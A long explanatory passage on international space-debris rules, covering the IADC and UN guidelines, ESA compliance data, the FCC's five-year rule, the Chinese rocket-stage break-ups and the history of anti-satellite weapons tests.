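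This design has survived several disputes between the members' governments. American law restricts NASA's bilateral cooperation with China, but the IADC is multilateral, and NASA and China's space agency are both members. An opinion article in Breaking Defense, written ahead of a meeting in Beijing, praised the committee as the one organisation to rise above the politics of space.

### What the guidelines ask

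Several IADC members had their own debris rules before there were common ones. NASA issued a safety standard in 1995 and Japan's space agency followed in 1996, according to a history by the International Academy of Astronautics (IAA). NASA and the Defense Department then turned the NASA standard into rules for the whole American government, presented them to industry in January 1998 and completed them in December 2000. Russia's agency issued its own standard in 2000. NASA's general counsel noted in *International Regulation of Orbital Debris* (Frankle, 2000) that proposals from national agencies were already influencing the IADC.

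The IADC adopted its guidelines by consensus in October 2002. The United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) lists them as a description of existing practices, and the IADC stressed "cost effectiveness". In February 2003 the IADC presented them to the United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), which also decides by consensus but has far more members, many with no rockets or satellites of their own. COPUOS set up a working group to draft a version that all its members could accept. The UN General Assembly endorsed the resulting *Space Debris Mitigation Guidelines* in December 2007. The European Space Policy Institute's *A Party for Everyone?* (2024) describes them as the IADC text with a wider circle of supporters.

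The UN text keeps the IADC's main rules but almost none of its numbers. The table compares the UN text with the fourth revision of the IADC guidelines, IADC (2025).

| What operators should do | Exception or softening in the UN text | IADC text of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release no debris in normal operation | If this is not feasible, minimise the effect | If not feasible, minimise the number, size and lifetime of the pieces |
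| Prevent accidental break-ups and passivate after the mission | None | The same, with the chance of an explosion during operation below 1 in 1,000 |
| Limit the risk of collision | Operators should "consider" a manoeuvre or a new launch time | Much the same, plus making satellites easier to track |
| Leave low Earth orbit after the mission | Avoid "long-term presence" if controlled removal is not possible | Leave as soon as practicable, within 25 years at most, with at least a 90 per cent chance of success |
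| Leave the geostationary ring after the mission | None | Stay clear of it for at least 100 years |
| Avoid intentional destruction that leaves long-lived debris | When "necessary", do it at low altitude | If it "cannot be avoided", do it at low altitude |

Two general clauses loosen the UN text further. Under the first, states should apply the guidelines "to the greatest extent feasible". Under the second, provisions of the UN space treaties, among other things, may justify exceptions. Those treaties guarantee every state the freedom to use space, so a government that wants an exception can find a legal argument for one.

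Neither set of guidelines names the states that asked for each qualification. Under consensus any member could have held out for one, and several had reason to want the exception for intentional break-ups. That exception closely matches earlier American practice. In 1985 the Pentagon planned to destroy a satellite in a weapons test. NASA warned about the debris and helped develop alternatives, including a lower target, but the Defense Secretary went ahead with the original plan. For another test involving a collision in orbit in 1986, the general in charge ordered that all the fragments fall out of orbit soon afterwards. The guidelines permit tests like the 1986 one. It is therefore plausible that the United States insisted on the exception, but Russia and China also had anti-satellite programmes and would have had the same motive.

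The agencies also agreed on rules too weak to stop the growth of debris. NASA simulations published alongside Johnson's history repeated the launch traffic of 2004 to 2011 for two centuries and assumed that no newly launched object exploded. When half of all satellites and rocket stages met the 25-year limit, debris grew about half as much as when none did. With 95 per cent compliance, the number of objects 10 cm or larger still rose by over 50 per cent on average.

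In June 2019 COPUOS adopted a broader set of 21 guidelines for the long-term sustainability of space activities. They recommend that states supervise their operators under national law, share contact details and orbital data, and check for close approaches between space objects. These guidelines are also voluntary, but states took almost a decade to agree on them.

### Four decisions behind the norm

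In 2021 the Aerospace Corporation, an American research organisation, published a framework that divides building a norm into four decisions. A government has to win support at home, choose which states to approach first, settle on a form of commitment, and decide how many states must accept the standard before it counts as a norm. The decisions affect one another. For example, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, so it requires much more support at home than guidelines do.

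The framework's case study of the UN guidelines begins with NASA and the Defense Department agreeing on American practices, which the White House then adopted. NASA, as the civilian partner, took them to the IADC, where other agencies could change the text before it went to the larger COPUOS. The guidelines were voluntary and sought general agreement among UN members. This approach won broad support within about six years, but states committed only weakly to complying.

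The framework explains well why NASA was the right messenger. The same text from the Pentagon would have looked like an attempt to restrict other countries' armed forces. But the case study begins with the American practices of the late 1990s, so it omits the previous decade, when the engineers had already shared how to keep rocket stages from exploding and accepted one another's data. A government that copied the four decisions without that groundwork might get a different result.

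The European Union's draft code of conduct for space activities was also voluntary, but the Europeans worked it out among themselves before presenting it to the rest of the world. Many other states saw it as a regional project they had no say in, and the effort stalled.

### Why rivals could accept the rules

Early contact among engineers explains much of the content of the guidelines. When COPUOS took up debris, the main space agencies already agreed on the causes of break-ups and on the remedies. Some people worked at both the IADC and the UN. SpaceNews reported that Johnson led the American delegation to the IADC and was the American technical expert on debris at the UN. Still, governments were involved early. NASA went to Moscow and Tokyo in 1989 under official policy, and the debris study group that China formed that year included its foreign ministry. Expert groups also prepared the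 sustainability guidelines, but those took much longer to agree.

The rules probably had to be voluntary, since any member of either committee could have blocked a binding text. But being voluntary was not enough to secure agreement, because the European code was also voluntary and failed.

The pattern of exceptions fits better with how much each rule demands of operators. The wording is firmest where compliance demands little or directly serves the operator's own interest. Passivation uses up fuel that has no further purpose, and the UN guidelines call for it without an exception. The same is true of clearing the geostationary ring, where a dead satellite endangers valuable neighbours that often belong to the same companies. Removing a satellite from low Earth orbit can demand much more, because it may need extra fuel that takes the place of useful equipment, and COPUOS left out the 25-year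 limit for doing so.

The rules also barely changed the balance between the rivals. Preventing Russian and Chinese rockets from exploding posed no threat to the United States, so NASA could share the remedy freely. If only one country had required its companies to reserve fuel for disposal, foreign competitors would have gained an advantage, and a common rule reduces that problem. Only the rule on intentional destruction might have affected military strength, but it left room for low-altitude tests and had no legal force. The UN subcommittee adopted it in February 2007, a month after China destroyed a satellite at high altitude, and China joined the consensus.

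With so few cases, the effects of cost and military balance are hard to separate, since the cheap measures were also the ones that gave no state an advantage. The American anti-satellite test of 1985 helps a little to distinguish them. NASA and the Pentagon had discussed using a lower target, among other options, but the experts' warning about debris did not change the plan because Congress had, in practice, limited the choice to that test or none. When the same experts advised on rocket stages, which involved no weapon, their advice generally prevailed.

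### The case for a binding treaty

Some writers think states should have agreed on stronger rules, or should do so now. Their usual model is the Montreal Protocol, which controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Stephen Garber and Lisa Ruth Rand argue for this approach in *A Montreal Protocol for Space Junk?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022). They treat debris as pollution and point out how quickly governments acted on ozone. British scientists announced the hole over Antarctica in 1985, governments signed the protocol in 1987, and it took effect in January 1989.

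Several features of the protocol could carry over to debris rules. It gives poorer countries money to help them comply, and similar aid could win over states that are new to space and did not cause the debris problem. Its members have amended it several times as the science changed. It allows exemptions for critical uses, much as the US Defense Secretary and the head of NASA can waive the American debris rules for an important launch. The protocol also restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stay outside it, which matters for rivals because it penalizes staying out. The debris guidelines have no such penalty, but the market-access rules that Jain and Rao propose would add one.

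But Garber and Rand also identify differences that weaken the parallel with ozone depletion. Researchers soon found affordable substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, whereas nobody has a proven way to remove old debris. People also feared skin cancer, but few know how much they depend on satellites.

Gershon Hasin, a legal scholar, argues in *Confronting Space Debris Through the Regime Evolution Approach* (2021) that lawyers cannot simply apply one problem's treaty regime to another, because every regime is a bargain among particular states with particular interests. He agrees that the present rules are inadequate, but expects rules to develop in stages, from coordination through cooperation to regulation. He recommends that states now build cooperation up from their own national rules.

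Space law since the 1970s supports doubts about a treaty. The most recent UN space treaty, the Moon agreement of 1979, had only 18 parties by 2021. The UN's disarmament conference has debated an arms race in space for four decades with little result. A 1963 treaty did ban nuclear tests in space, but a nuclear explosion is hard to hide and only a few countries could then cause one.

A treaty limited to accidental explosions might have been possible in 2002, since the remedy was cheap and the main launching states already had it. But it would have added the least, because rocket makers had their own reasons to use the remedy. A treaty would have mattered most for disposal and weapons tests, but the same governments insisted on exceptions for these, or at least accepted them, even in a non-binding text. They would probably have demanded the same exceptions in a treaty or refused to sign.

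The Montreal Protocol also began modestly. Its first version required members only to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by the end of the century, and later amendments turned this into a near-total ban. The IADC has likewise tightened its guidelines, adding a target for successful disposal in 2020 and rules for large constellations in 2025. COPUOS has not changed its 2007 guidelines, and any change would need the agreement of many more governments.

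## Who follows the debris rules, and why

Nobody can force a state to follow the debris guidelines, so how operators dispose of their old satellites and rocket stages is a fair test of voluntary restraint. ESA publishes the fullest record each year. According to its May 2026 issue, light satellites comply at a very high rate, heavy ones at a much lower rate, and rocket stages far more often than they did ten years ago. But many satellites comply without any effort by their owners, because they fly so low that air drag will bring them down within the time limit.

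### How ESA measures compliance

ESA uses tracking data instead of asking owners, because some would not answer and ESA could not identify them all. If a satellite can manoeuvre, ESA usually treats its mission as over once it has gone a full calendar year without manoeuvring, which is why the satellite figures stop at 2024. ESA can't use this test for satellites without engines, so it assumes they worked for about as long as satellites of the same kind with engines.

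ESA then calculates how long the object will stay in orbit. Because an active sun increases the drag, ESA repeats the calculation for borderline cases from different points in the sun's 11-year cycle and normally takes the median. The object meets the 25-year limit if it will be gone within 25 years of the end of its mission. ESA revises some of these estimates from one issue to the next.

Tracking reveals less about the other rules. When an operator empties a satellite's tanks, the effect on its path can look like an ordinary manoeuvre, so ESA does not count how many operators do it. A failure to do it becomes apparent only if the satellite breaks up. Propulsion faults caused 43 per cent of the break-ups of the last ten years, compared with 28 per cent over the whole space age. The rule against discarding parts such as lens covers is easier to check, and operators largely keep it. In 2025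 they put more than 4,700 satellites and rocket stages into orbit and added only 25 discarded parts.

ESA deliberately leaves ownership out of its figures, so readers can learn how many heavy satellites were left too high but not which countries left them there. This probably makes the figures easier for governments to accept, but it also spares the worst performers embarrassment.

### Satellites that comply without trying

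Among satellites that have ended their missions since 2020, between 86 and 99 per cent of those under 1,000 kg, depending on their weight, were in orbits that meet the 25-year limit, compared with 57 per cent of heavier ones. ESA also records whether the operator did anything to bring the satellite down, and the results differ when this is taken into account. The table gives percentages of the satellites in each weight class.

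| Weight | Low enough, no action | Low enough, lowered anyway | Too high, lowered enough | Steered into the atmosphere | Tried and fell short | Too high, no attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 99.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 10–100 kg | 86.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| 100–1,000 kg | 40.0 | 51.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 7.1 |
| Over 1,000 kg | 37 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 39 |

Most of these satellites gave up nothing, so the ones that flew too high are a better test of restraint. Only about one in twelve of those weighing 100 to 1,000 kg came down far enough, as did about one in eight of the heaviest. The share for the heaviest rises to roughly one in four if every satellite that its operator steered into the atmosphere would otherwise have stayed up too long. In its projections, ESA assumes a disposal success rate of only 15 per cent for satellites outside the large constellations.

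ESA also publishes a measure that makes compliance look better, the share of satellites that made a successful attempt to comply. It ranged from 5 to 85 per cent over the last decade and is rising. It excludes satellites that were already low enough to comply and did nothing, but includes those that were low enough and came down sooner than required. Most recent successes are in the second group.

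Operators choose low orbits mainly for reasons unrelated to debris. A communications satellite closer to the ground has a stronger signal and a shorter delay, and a camera can capture finer detail. Very small satellites usually have no engine and go wherever a shared rocket takes them. *Zero Debris Introduction* (Lemmens, Letizia et al., 2026) notes that the most popular orbits now clear themselves in under 25 years "by selection". The orbits benefit whatever the motive, but flying a satellite low because it works better there is little evidence that competitors will make sacrifices for the common good.

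### What the large constellations change

The 51 per cent of mid-sized satellites that were low enough to meet the 25-year limit unaided, but were brought down early anyway, are harder to dismiss as evidence of restraint. Their operators used fuel, and often gave up some working life, to do this. Most of these satellites belong to constellations, which ESA defines as groups of at least 20 satellites launched over more than a year to work as one system.

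A constellation's owner has good reason to bring its satellites down early. A dead satellite that sinks slowly through a crowded shell mostly endangers the same company's other satellites. The owner therefore bears a large share of the harm and, by the payoff rule, should take more care. National licences may also require an early descent. We cannot separate the two motives using ESA's figures, but neither is pure goodwill.

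Constellations are so large that a few companies can shift the world's average compliance rate. ESA notes that the retirement of one older communications constellation in 2018 and 2019 produced a visible jump in successful disposals. Constellations now use such low orbits that almost 90 per cent of their satellites comply naturally. Much of the improvement in low Earth orbit is therefore a by-product of one business model, and a different one could undo it.

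China's Qianfan constellation flies between 800 and 1,160 km, has just reached 200 satellites and should eventually have 15,000, according to *China dumping more rocket bodies in space, endangering low Earth orbit satellites*, a June 2026 article in Breaking Defense. Drag at those heights is too weak to bring dead satellites down quickly, so each one will need a working engine and enough fuel to leave orbit at the end of its life. Even if 90 per cent of them did so, which is the usual target, each full generation would leave 1,500 dead satellites in orbit.

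### Rocket stages

Rocket stages are the stronger evidence of change. Ten years ago, operators steered about 10 per cent of them back into the atmosphere after launch. Now they steer over 65 per cent. In this practice, called controlled re-entry, the operator restarts the engine and aims the stage at an empty stretch of ocean, which also protects people on the ground. Each year over the same decade, 60 to 90 per cent of the mass of used stages met the 25-year limit.

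ESA also attributes part of this gain to constellations. A rocket that releases its satellites a few hundred kilometres up needs little fuel to bring its stage down, and a company that launches there every week wants the route clear. Bringing a stage down from 800 km or more takes much more fuel.

The compliance rate has improved, but debris has not fallen because launches have grown faster than compliance. Darren McKnight of LeoLabs, an American company that tracks objects in orbit by radar, calculates that the mass of rocket stages left in low Earth orbit each year is greater than it was more than 20 years ago, before the guidelines had taken hold. In *US-China relations may be the biggest near-term threat*, de Selding reports that the new stages often end up in the same crowded regions as the old ones. Used stages make up about two-thirds of ESA's risk index, so the minority left in orbit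 matter more than the majority that come down.

### Why geostationary operators do better

Operators tried to move between 85 and 100 per cent of the geostationary satellites that reached the end of their lives in the last decade out of that orbit, and moved 70 to 90 per cent far enough. 2015 and 2022 were notably bad years. Most of these satellites are large, but operators of large satellites in low orbit comply far less often.

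Far enough has an exact meaning. Sunlight pushes on a dead satellite and slowly stretches its orbit, so that its lowest point may dip back into the ring. The guidelines therefore ask for a nearly circular orbit whose lowest point is at least

ΔH = 235 + 1000·C·A/m

kilometres above the ring. Here A/m is the satellite's area in square metres divided by its mass in kilograms, and C, usually between 1 and 2, expresses how strongly sunlight pushes on it. A satellite with C = 1.5 and A/m = 0.02 has to climb 265 km. An operator can also comply by showing that the satellite will stay out of the ring for 100 years.

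Raising a satellite 300 km above the geostationary ring takes little fuel. By a standard calculation, it requires a change in speed of about 11 metres per second, roughly what the satellite uses in three months to hold its position. A satellite at 800 km needs several times as much to come down within 25 years, and nearly 20 times as much to re-enter at once. Still, a geostationary operator gives up significant revenue, since the same fuel could support three more months of television broadcasts.

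Operators' need to reuse their slots explains less than it seems to about why they clear them, because a dead satellite does not stay in its slot. The Earth's uneven gravity pulls it along the geostationary ring, either steadily round or back and forth across other satellites' positions. Of the 1,869 satellites that ESA classifies near the ring, 201 are swinging back and forth. An operator that abandoned its satellite would therefore usually get the slot back, but the satellite would endanger everyone who uses the ring, including the operator for as long as it stays in business there. That danger would persist because nothing clears the ring naturally.

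Following the rules in geostationary orbit is both cheap and in operators' own interest, so the good record there doesn't show which reason matters more. Low Earth orbit provides some evidence. Operators there rarely discard loose parts any more, even though a lens cover at 800 km threatens its owner little more than anyone else. This suggests that a rule can succeed just because it is cheap to follow. Constellation owners accept moderate costs when much of the danger is to their own satellites. Most owners do nothing when disposal is expensive and the danger falls mostly on others, as with a single heavy satellite at 800 km.

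### From 25 years to five

In September 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio in the United States, cut the time a satellite may stay in low Earth orbit after its mission ends from 25 years to five. The rule covers satellites launched from late September 2024 onward, including those of foreign operators that want to serve American customers. In 2023 the European Space Agency (ESA) began requiring satellites in its own projects to come down in less than five years, with a chance below 1 in 1,000 of hitting anything larger than 1 cm on the way.

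ESA finds that overall compliance differs by about 10 percentage points between the two limits, and takes this as a sign that the world could meet the stricter one. The results vary widely between weight classes.

| Weight | Meet the 25-year limit | Meet the 5-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 99% | 92% |
| 10–100 kg | 88% | 67% |
| 100–1,000 kg | 92% | 88% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 57% | 40% |

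Under a five-year rule, compliance barely changes for mid-sized satellites because constellation satellites were already coming down quickly. It falls 21 points for satellites of 10 to 100 kg, few of which can come down sooner without an engine or a ride to a lower orbit. The rule therefore requires little of the biggest operators and much more of universities, small companies and the owners of heavy satellites.

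ESA's own projects show that the stricter rules are hard to follow even for an agency that wants to lead. Its policy applied immediately to every mission it contributes to, but missions already past preliminary design keep their original design rules because changing a half-built satellite is expensive. Only ESA's Director General can grant an exception. Letizia, Ventura and colleagues found in *Lessons Learnt from the First 18 Months* that ESA itself would operate only 48 per cent of the missions it reviewed in 2024. It can require the other satellites to be able to comply, but it cannot ensure that their operators do so.

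By January 2026, 57 per cent of the missions that ESA contributes to were closely aligned with its new principles, according to *Status of ESA Missions Compliance and Evolution of Requirements* (Letizia, de Courson and colleagues, 2026). Small missions often adapted quickly to the five-year rule, although few launches go to orbits low enough to guarantee compliance. Fewer than half of the projects met the requirements to build satellites that another craft could remove, or to react promptly to collision warnings. ESA intends to tighten the rules again by 2030, perhaps raising the required chance of successful disposal from 90 per cent to between 93 and 95 per cent.

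### How guidelines become licence conditions

Unlike the guidelines, the FCC's rule is legally binding. The Outer Space Treaty requires a state to authorise and supervise what its companies do in space, so companies need a licence, and a regulator can make a voluntary guideline a condition of that licence. Since 2004, the FCC has asked applicants for a plan to limit debris. In 2023 it fined the television company Dish $150,000, the agency's first penalty over debris. Dish had promised to raise an old satellite 300 km above the geostationary ring, but the satellite ran low on fuel and stopped at about 122 km.

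A fine of that size would not worry a large company, but the risk of losing a future licence might. D'Amico, Bogdanowitsch and Wang (2025, in *Space Safety and Sustainability*) list ineffective enforcement among the main weaknesses of both American and international space policy.

Licences also leave large gaps. The FCC does not license the American government's own satellites, and its five-year rule applies to satellites but not to the rocket stages that carry most of the risk. Each regulator can bind only its own country's companies and foreign companies that want to sell in its market. A Chinese state company that launches Chinese satellites for Chinese customers does not need an American licence.

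Once a rule is a licence condition, a company that follows it is no longer showing restraint in the strict sense, because it has no choice. The government is now the one showing restraint, because it has accepted a cost for its own industry that its rivals may not match. The United States did this in 2022 without waiting for Russia or China. It had the most satellites in orbit, but most of them already flew low enough to comply, so the burden was lighter than it would have been for a country with the same number of satellites at 1,000 km.

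### The Zero Debris Charter

ESA has also tried to recruit others through the Zero Debris Charter, which it launched in 2023. The charter has no legal force but sets common targets for 2030. Each object should have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of creating debris through a break-up or collision over its time in orbit. Operators should have at least a 99 per cent chance of clearing the busy orbits after a mission, using another craft to remove the satellite if necessary. The debris guidelines set this figure at 90 per cent, which is too low to stop the growth of debris.

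Lemmens and colleagues counted 231 signatories to the Zero Debris Charter from 34 countries in June 2026. Most are companies, research institutes and agencies, so a country can be counted without its government having signed. Twelve European governments were the first to sign, in May 2024. They included none of the four states that have destroyed satellites in weapons tests. SpaceX, which owns most of the world's working satellites, was not among the first companies to sign. India's space agency had announced its own goal of debris-free missions by 2030 in April 2024.

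The charter's members chose to join, so their good behaviour would be weak evidence of its effect. The charter may still help by giving engineers a shared target and a forum to work out how to reach it. But without the largest operators, it could stall as the European code of conduct did.

### The Long March 6A break-ups

Two upper stages of China's Long March 6A rocket, each weighing about six tonnes, have broken up in the part of low Earth orbit where debris does the most lasting harm. The first broke up on 12 November 2022, at an altitude of 814 to 847 km. The second broke up on 6 August 2024, at 798 to 856 km, on the day it delivered the first Qianfan satellites. ESA describes both as energetic break-ups soon after launch and assumes the propulsion system was at fault. ESA now counts their fragments as a separate category in its statistics on close approaches.

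ESA lists three break-ups for 2025, and none involved a Long March 6A stage, which could mean that engineers had fixed the fault or only that they were lucky. Dexter (2026), in *Китайская ракета Long March 6C разрушилась на орбите*, reports from LeoLabs data that the second stage of a related rocket, the Long March 6C, broke up in August 2026, two days after launch. If the two rockets share the fault, engineers have not fixed it. NASA helped China directly in 1991, but American law now makes that hard.

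The Zhuque-2E, a commercial Chinese rocket, had broken up two months earlier. Ruher (2026), in *L'explosion inattendue d'une fusée chinoise menace les satellites Starlink*, estimates that the breakup created 100 to 150 new pieces of debris. The stage probably failed just as it was due to fire its engine for a safe descent, according to *Kineska komercijalna raketa ugrozila bezbednost Starlink satelita* (2026). If so, the operator was trying to follow the rules but failed.

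Stone (2026), in *Cross the sea by deceiving the sky*, asks whether China might be exploiting such accidents to wear down Starlink, whose satellites must dodge the fragments. Stone offers no evidence of intent and concedes the answer may be no. There are good reasons to doubt the idea. Both of the summer's break-ups happened below 500 km, where drag will clear most of the fragments fairly soon and where China's own space station also flies. The Long March 6A fragments are in or near the orbits China's Qianfan constellation is meant to fill.

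### Compliance by country

Since ESA does not name owners, comparisons between countries come from elsewhere and usually measure debris, not compliance. The National Law Review cites a finding by Curlee and Kahn that the United States, Russia and China are responsible for nearly 95 per cent of the catalogued debris still in orbit, and that 20 broken-up satellites and rocket stages account for nearly 73 per cent. Because those figures largely reflect a small number of breakups over six decades, they are a poor guide to who follows the rules now.

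The mass of abandoned rocket stages is a better guide, because any stage above 600 km was left there either before the rules existed or despite them. *Analyst on China's Spent Rocket Stages* (Summarised Essays, 2026) reports estimates by Jim Shell, an independent analyst, for altitudes of 600 to 2,000 km. Russia has about 800 tonnes there, much of it Soviet, and the total is steady or falling. The United States has about 57 tonnes, also steady. China has 252 tonnes, up from less than 100 five years ago. That increase of more than 150 tonnes equals the weight of at least 25 Long March 6A stages.

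LeoLabs similarly found, according to Breaking Defense, that China is leaving rocket stages in low Earth orbit at an ever-increasing pace and that three have exploded in the last four years. LeoLabs is an American company in a field that both countries' armed forces follow closely, so it may not be impartial, but Shell's estimate supports its finding. China is therefore falling short of rules it helped make.

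Part of the gap between China and the United States comes from a difference in altitude. American launches have multiplied too, but most of them carry Starlink satellites to low orbits, from which bringing the stage down takes little fuel. Chinese rockets that deliver satellites above 800 km need much more fuel to bring down each stage. A similar difference in altitude makes light satellites look more compliant than heavy ones.

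## Weapons tests in orbit from 1962 to 2021

Weapons tests show more directly than launch habits how much rivals will give up to keep orbits clean. A government that destroys a satellite in a test creates debris immediately and on purpose, and it can nearly always avoid this by choosing a lower target, a target that is not in orbit, or no target. An operator who abandons a rocket stage at 800 km saves fuel, and debris follows only if the stage later breaks up.

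Armed forces had carried out about 75 known anti-satellite tests by early 2022, 17 of which hit a target in space, according to *What kinetic ASAT testing tells us about space security governance*, a report by the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares. Samson and Brett count 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from tests by the United States, Russia, China and India, of which 2,773 are still in orbit (*2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*).

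### The Starfish Prime explosion

The United States carried out the first weapons test that damaged other countries' satellites, though the test was not aimed at any satellite. On 9 July 1962 it exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear bomb, called Starfish Prime, about 400 km above the Pacific. The Earth's magnetic field trapped fast electrons from the explosion in a belt around the planet. Scientific American reports that the flow of electrons was a hundred times what scientists had predicted. The belt lasted at least ten years, according to National Geographic's *Why the US once set off a nuclear bomb in space*.

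Most of the damage came gradually, as the electrons wore out solar cells. *Spacecraft Charging Effects on Satellites Following Starfish Event* (Wenaas, 1978) reviews the records satellite by satellite. Test panels on two American satellites, Transit 4B and TRAAC, lost about 17 per cent of their output in the 236 days before the explosion and 22 per cent in the 25 days after it. Transit 4B stopped transmitting on 2 August and TRAAC soon afterwards. Britain's first satellite, Ariel 1, ran short of power within 104 hours of the explosion. Telstar, which relayed the first live television across the Atlantic, was launched into the new belt a day after the explosion and failed the following February.

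Wenaas attributes the early failure of at least four satellites to the Starfish Prime explosion. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, lists six affected satellites, including the Soviet Kosmos 5 and the American Injun 1. The longer list probably includes satellites that were damaged but did not fail immediately, since Injun 1 kept working until December. Even four was a large loss, because only around two dozen satellites were working at the time, according to The Space Review's *Remembering Starfish Prime*.

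### Why three governments signed the 1963 treaty

On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. These were the three countries whose satellites Starfish had damaged, so the treaty could be read as a response to that damage.

The order of events counts against that reading. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), which introduces a collection of declassified American documents, traces the idea of a ban on tests in these three places to an American proposal of 1959. In the spring of 1960, two years before Starfish, the negotiators agreed on the outline of a ban that already covered outer space. The agreement fell through that May, after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane.

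Fallout did much more to push governments to negotiate. The three countries exploded 231 nuclear devices in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. In 1954 fallout from an American test reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. According to JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, scientists found radioactive deposits in wheat and milk in the northern United States in 1959, and public protest grew. Governments also had strategic motives. Washington hoped a ban would make it harder for China to build a bomb, and Moscow feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both more eager to settle. Kennedy's (1963) *Radio and Television Address to the American People* presented the treaty mainly in terms of national security, fallout, world tension and the spread of nuclear weapons, rather than satellites.

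The United States and the Soviet Union set off more nuclear devices at high altitude in October and November 1962, even though they already knew that Starfish had damaged satellites. Starfish probably made the ban on tests in space easier for the armed forces to accept, since it showed that such an explosion also harms the satellites of the country that sets it off, but it is hard to credit the test with more than that.

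The treaty did not cover underground tests because negotiators could not agree on how to check for them. The Americans considered eight to ten inspections a year sufficient and might have accepted five or six, but the Soviets never offered more than three. Both countries gave up the tests that did the most harm to others and were easiest for outsiders to detect, but went on improving their weapons through underground tests. France and China did not sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards, though neither has ever exploded a nuclear device in space.

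### Conditional restraint in the 1980s

The treaty did not cover weapons without nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union developed an interceptor that went into orbit, approached its target and exploded beside it. The country ran a series of tests between 1968 and 1971 and 13 more from 1976 to 1982, according to The Space Review's *Why the US should ban kinetic anti-satellite weapons*. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning such weapons in the late 1970s, but the talks ended after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

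In August 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov announced that his country would not put anti-satellite weapons into space as long as other states also refrained. The United States was then preparing a small missile for launch from an F-15 fighter in flight. On 13 September 1985 the missile struck Solwind, a working American solar research satellite, at 555 km and broke it into more than 285 trackable pieces. NASA had calculated before the test that fragments would stay in orbit into the 1990s and that the space station it was planning would need heavier shields. The arms control expert Michael Krepon notes in *Space Diplomacy and an International Code of Conduct*, published by E-International Relations, that fourteen years after the test one fragment came within a mile of the International Space Station.

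Andropov's condition no longer held, but Moscow did not resume its tests. Later that year the US Congress barred tests of the F-15 weapon against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union refrained from testing its own. The next year President Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban, according to the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*. The Air Force complied by aiming its remaining test missiles at stars, whose infrared light the sensor could track. A 1986 missile-defence experiment, in which two American craft collided in low orbit, fell outside the ban. The Pentagon gave up the F-15 weapon in 1988.

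The ban closely resembles the strategy that sustains a truce in repeated games. But in those games each player controls its own moves, whereas Congress had to impose the ban on a president who wanted to keep testing. After 1986 no state destroyed a satellite for twenty years.

Concern about debris explains little of that restraint, which Krepon attributes to the role of satellites in nuclear deterrence. Both sides relied on satellites to warn of a missile attack, so attacking a satellite might have looked like the start of a nuclear war. Tests helped prepare for a kind of war that neither side wanted to start. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the United States no longer had a rival whose satellites it urgently needed to threaten, so it is impossible to tell how long the bargain would have lasted otherwise.

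### Four satellites destroyed since 2007

China broke the pause in January 2007, and the United States, India and Russia later destroyed satellites as well. All four fired missiles from the ground or the sea at their own satellites. A guided vehicle separates from the rocket and steers into the satellite's path, and the speed of the collision destroys the satellite without any explosive.

| | China | United States | India | Russia |
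|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 11 January 2007 | 20 February 2008 | 27 March 2019 | 15 November 2021 |
| Target | Ageing weather satellite | Failed spy satellite, about to fall | Satellite launched as a target | Dead Soviet spy satellite |
| Altitude | 865 km | About 250 km | About 280 km | 480 km |
| Tracked fragments | 3,536 | About 175 | About 130 | 1,500 at first, later over 1,800 |
| How long they stayed | Over 2,500 still up after 18 years | 90% gone in two months, the last after 20 | 90% gone in 13 months, three pieces left at the end of 2021 | Most expected down within three years, some only after a decade or more |
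| Stated reason | Silence for 12 days, then a statement that the test threatened no country | To keep toxic fuel from reaching the ground | To show that India could defend its satellites | To test a weapon; officials denied any danger from debris |
| Foreign reaction | Formal protests from several governments | Russia suspected a weapons test; China asked for data | Mostly muted; sharp criticism from the head of NASA | Swift condemnation by the United States and its allies |

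The altitude of the fragments matters more than their number. The Chinese fragments are so high that there is little air to slow them, and Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, a 2025 briefing for American officials, found that more than 2,500 were still in orbit. They must account for about nine in ten of the remaining test fragments.

Multiplying the number of fragments by the years they stay in orbit gives a rough measure of a test's harm. The Chinese test had produced more than 45,000 fragment-years by 2025. The Indian test would have produced about 140 if all 130 fragments had stayed up for 13 months, and the few that lasted longer add little. By this measure, the Chinese test was more than 200 times as harmful as the Indian one. The Russian test produced about 5,400 fragment-years if every piece stayed up for three years, plus whatever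 the longest-lasting pieces add. The measure ignores how many satellites the fragments pass on their way down, and there were far more satellites below 600 km by 2021 than in 2007.

Destroying a satellite in a low orbit can still throw fragments much higher. The Indian government assured other countries that its test would leave no lasting debris, but some pieces flew to heights above 2,000 km. These fragments return on each orbit to the height of the collision, about 280 km, where drag gradually brings them down. Until then, they pass through all the heights in between. NASA warned that at least 24 Indian pieces endangered the International Space Station, which flies more than 100 km above the point of impact.

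The stated reasons deserve some doubt. The American satellite carried a full tank of hydrazine, a toxic fuel, and Washington consulted other states before it fired. But failed satellites had fallen to Earth before without anyone shooting them down, and the shot came 13 months after China's test. Many observers took it as a reply in kind. Project Ploughshares notes that India developed its weapon after the Chinese test, and analysts generally read India's test as a message to China. China's test therefore led two other states to demonstrate the same ability, which must have reduced any advantage China gained.

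### How China kept testing without leaving debris

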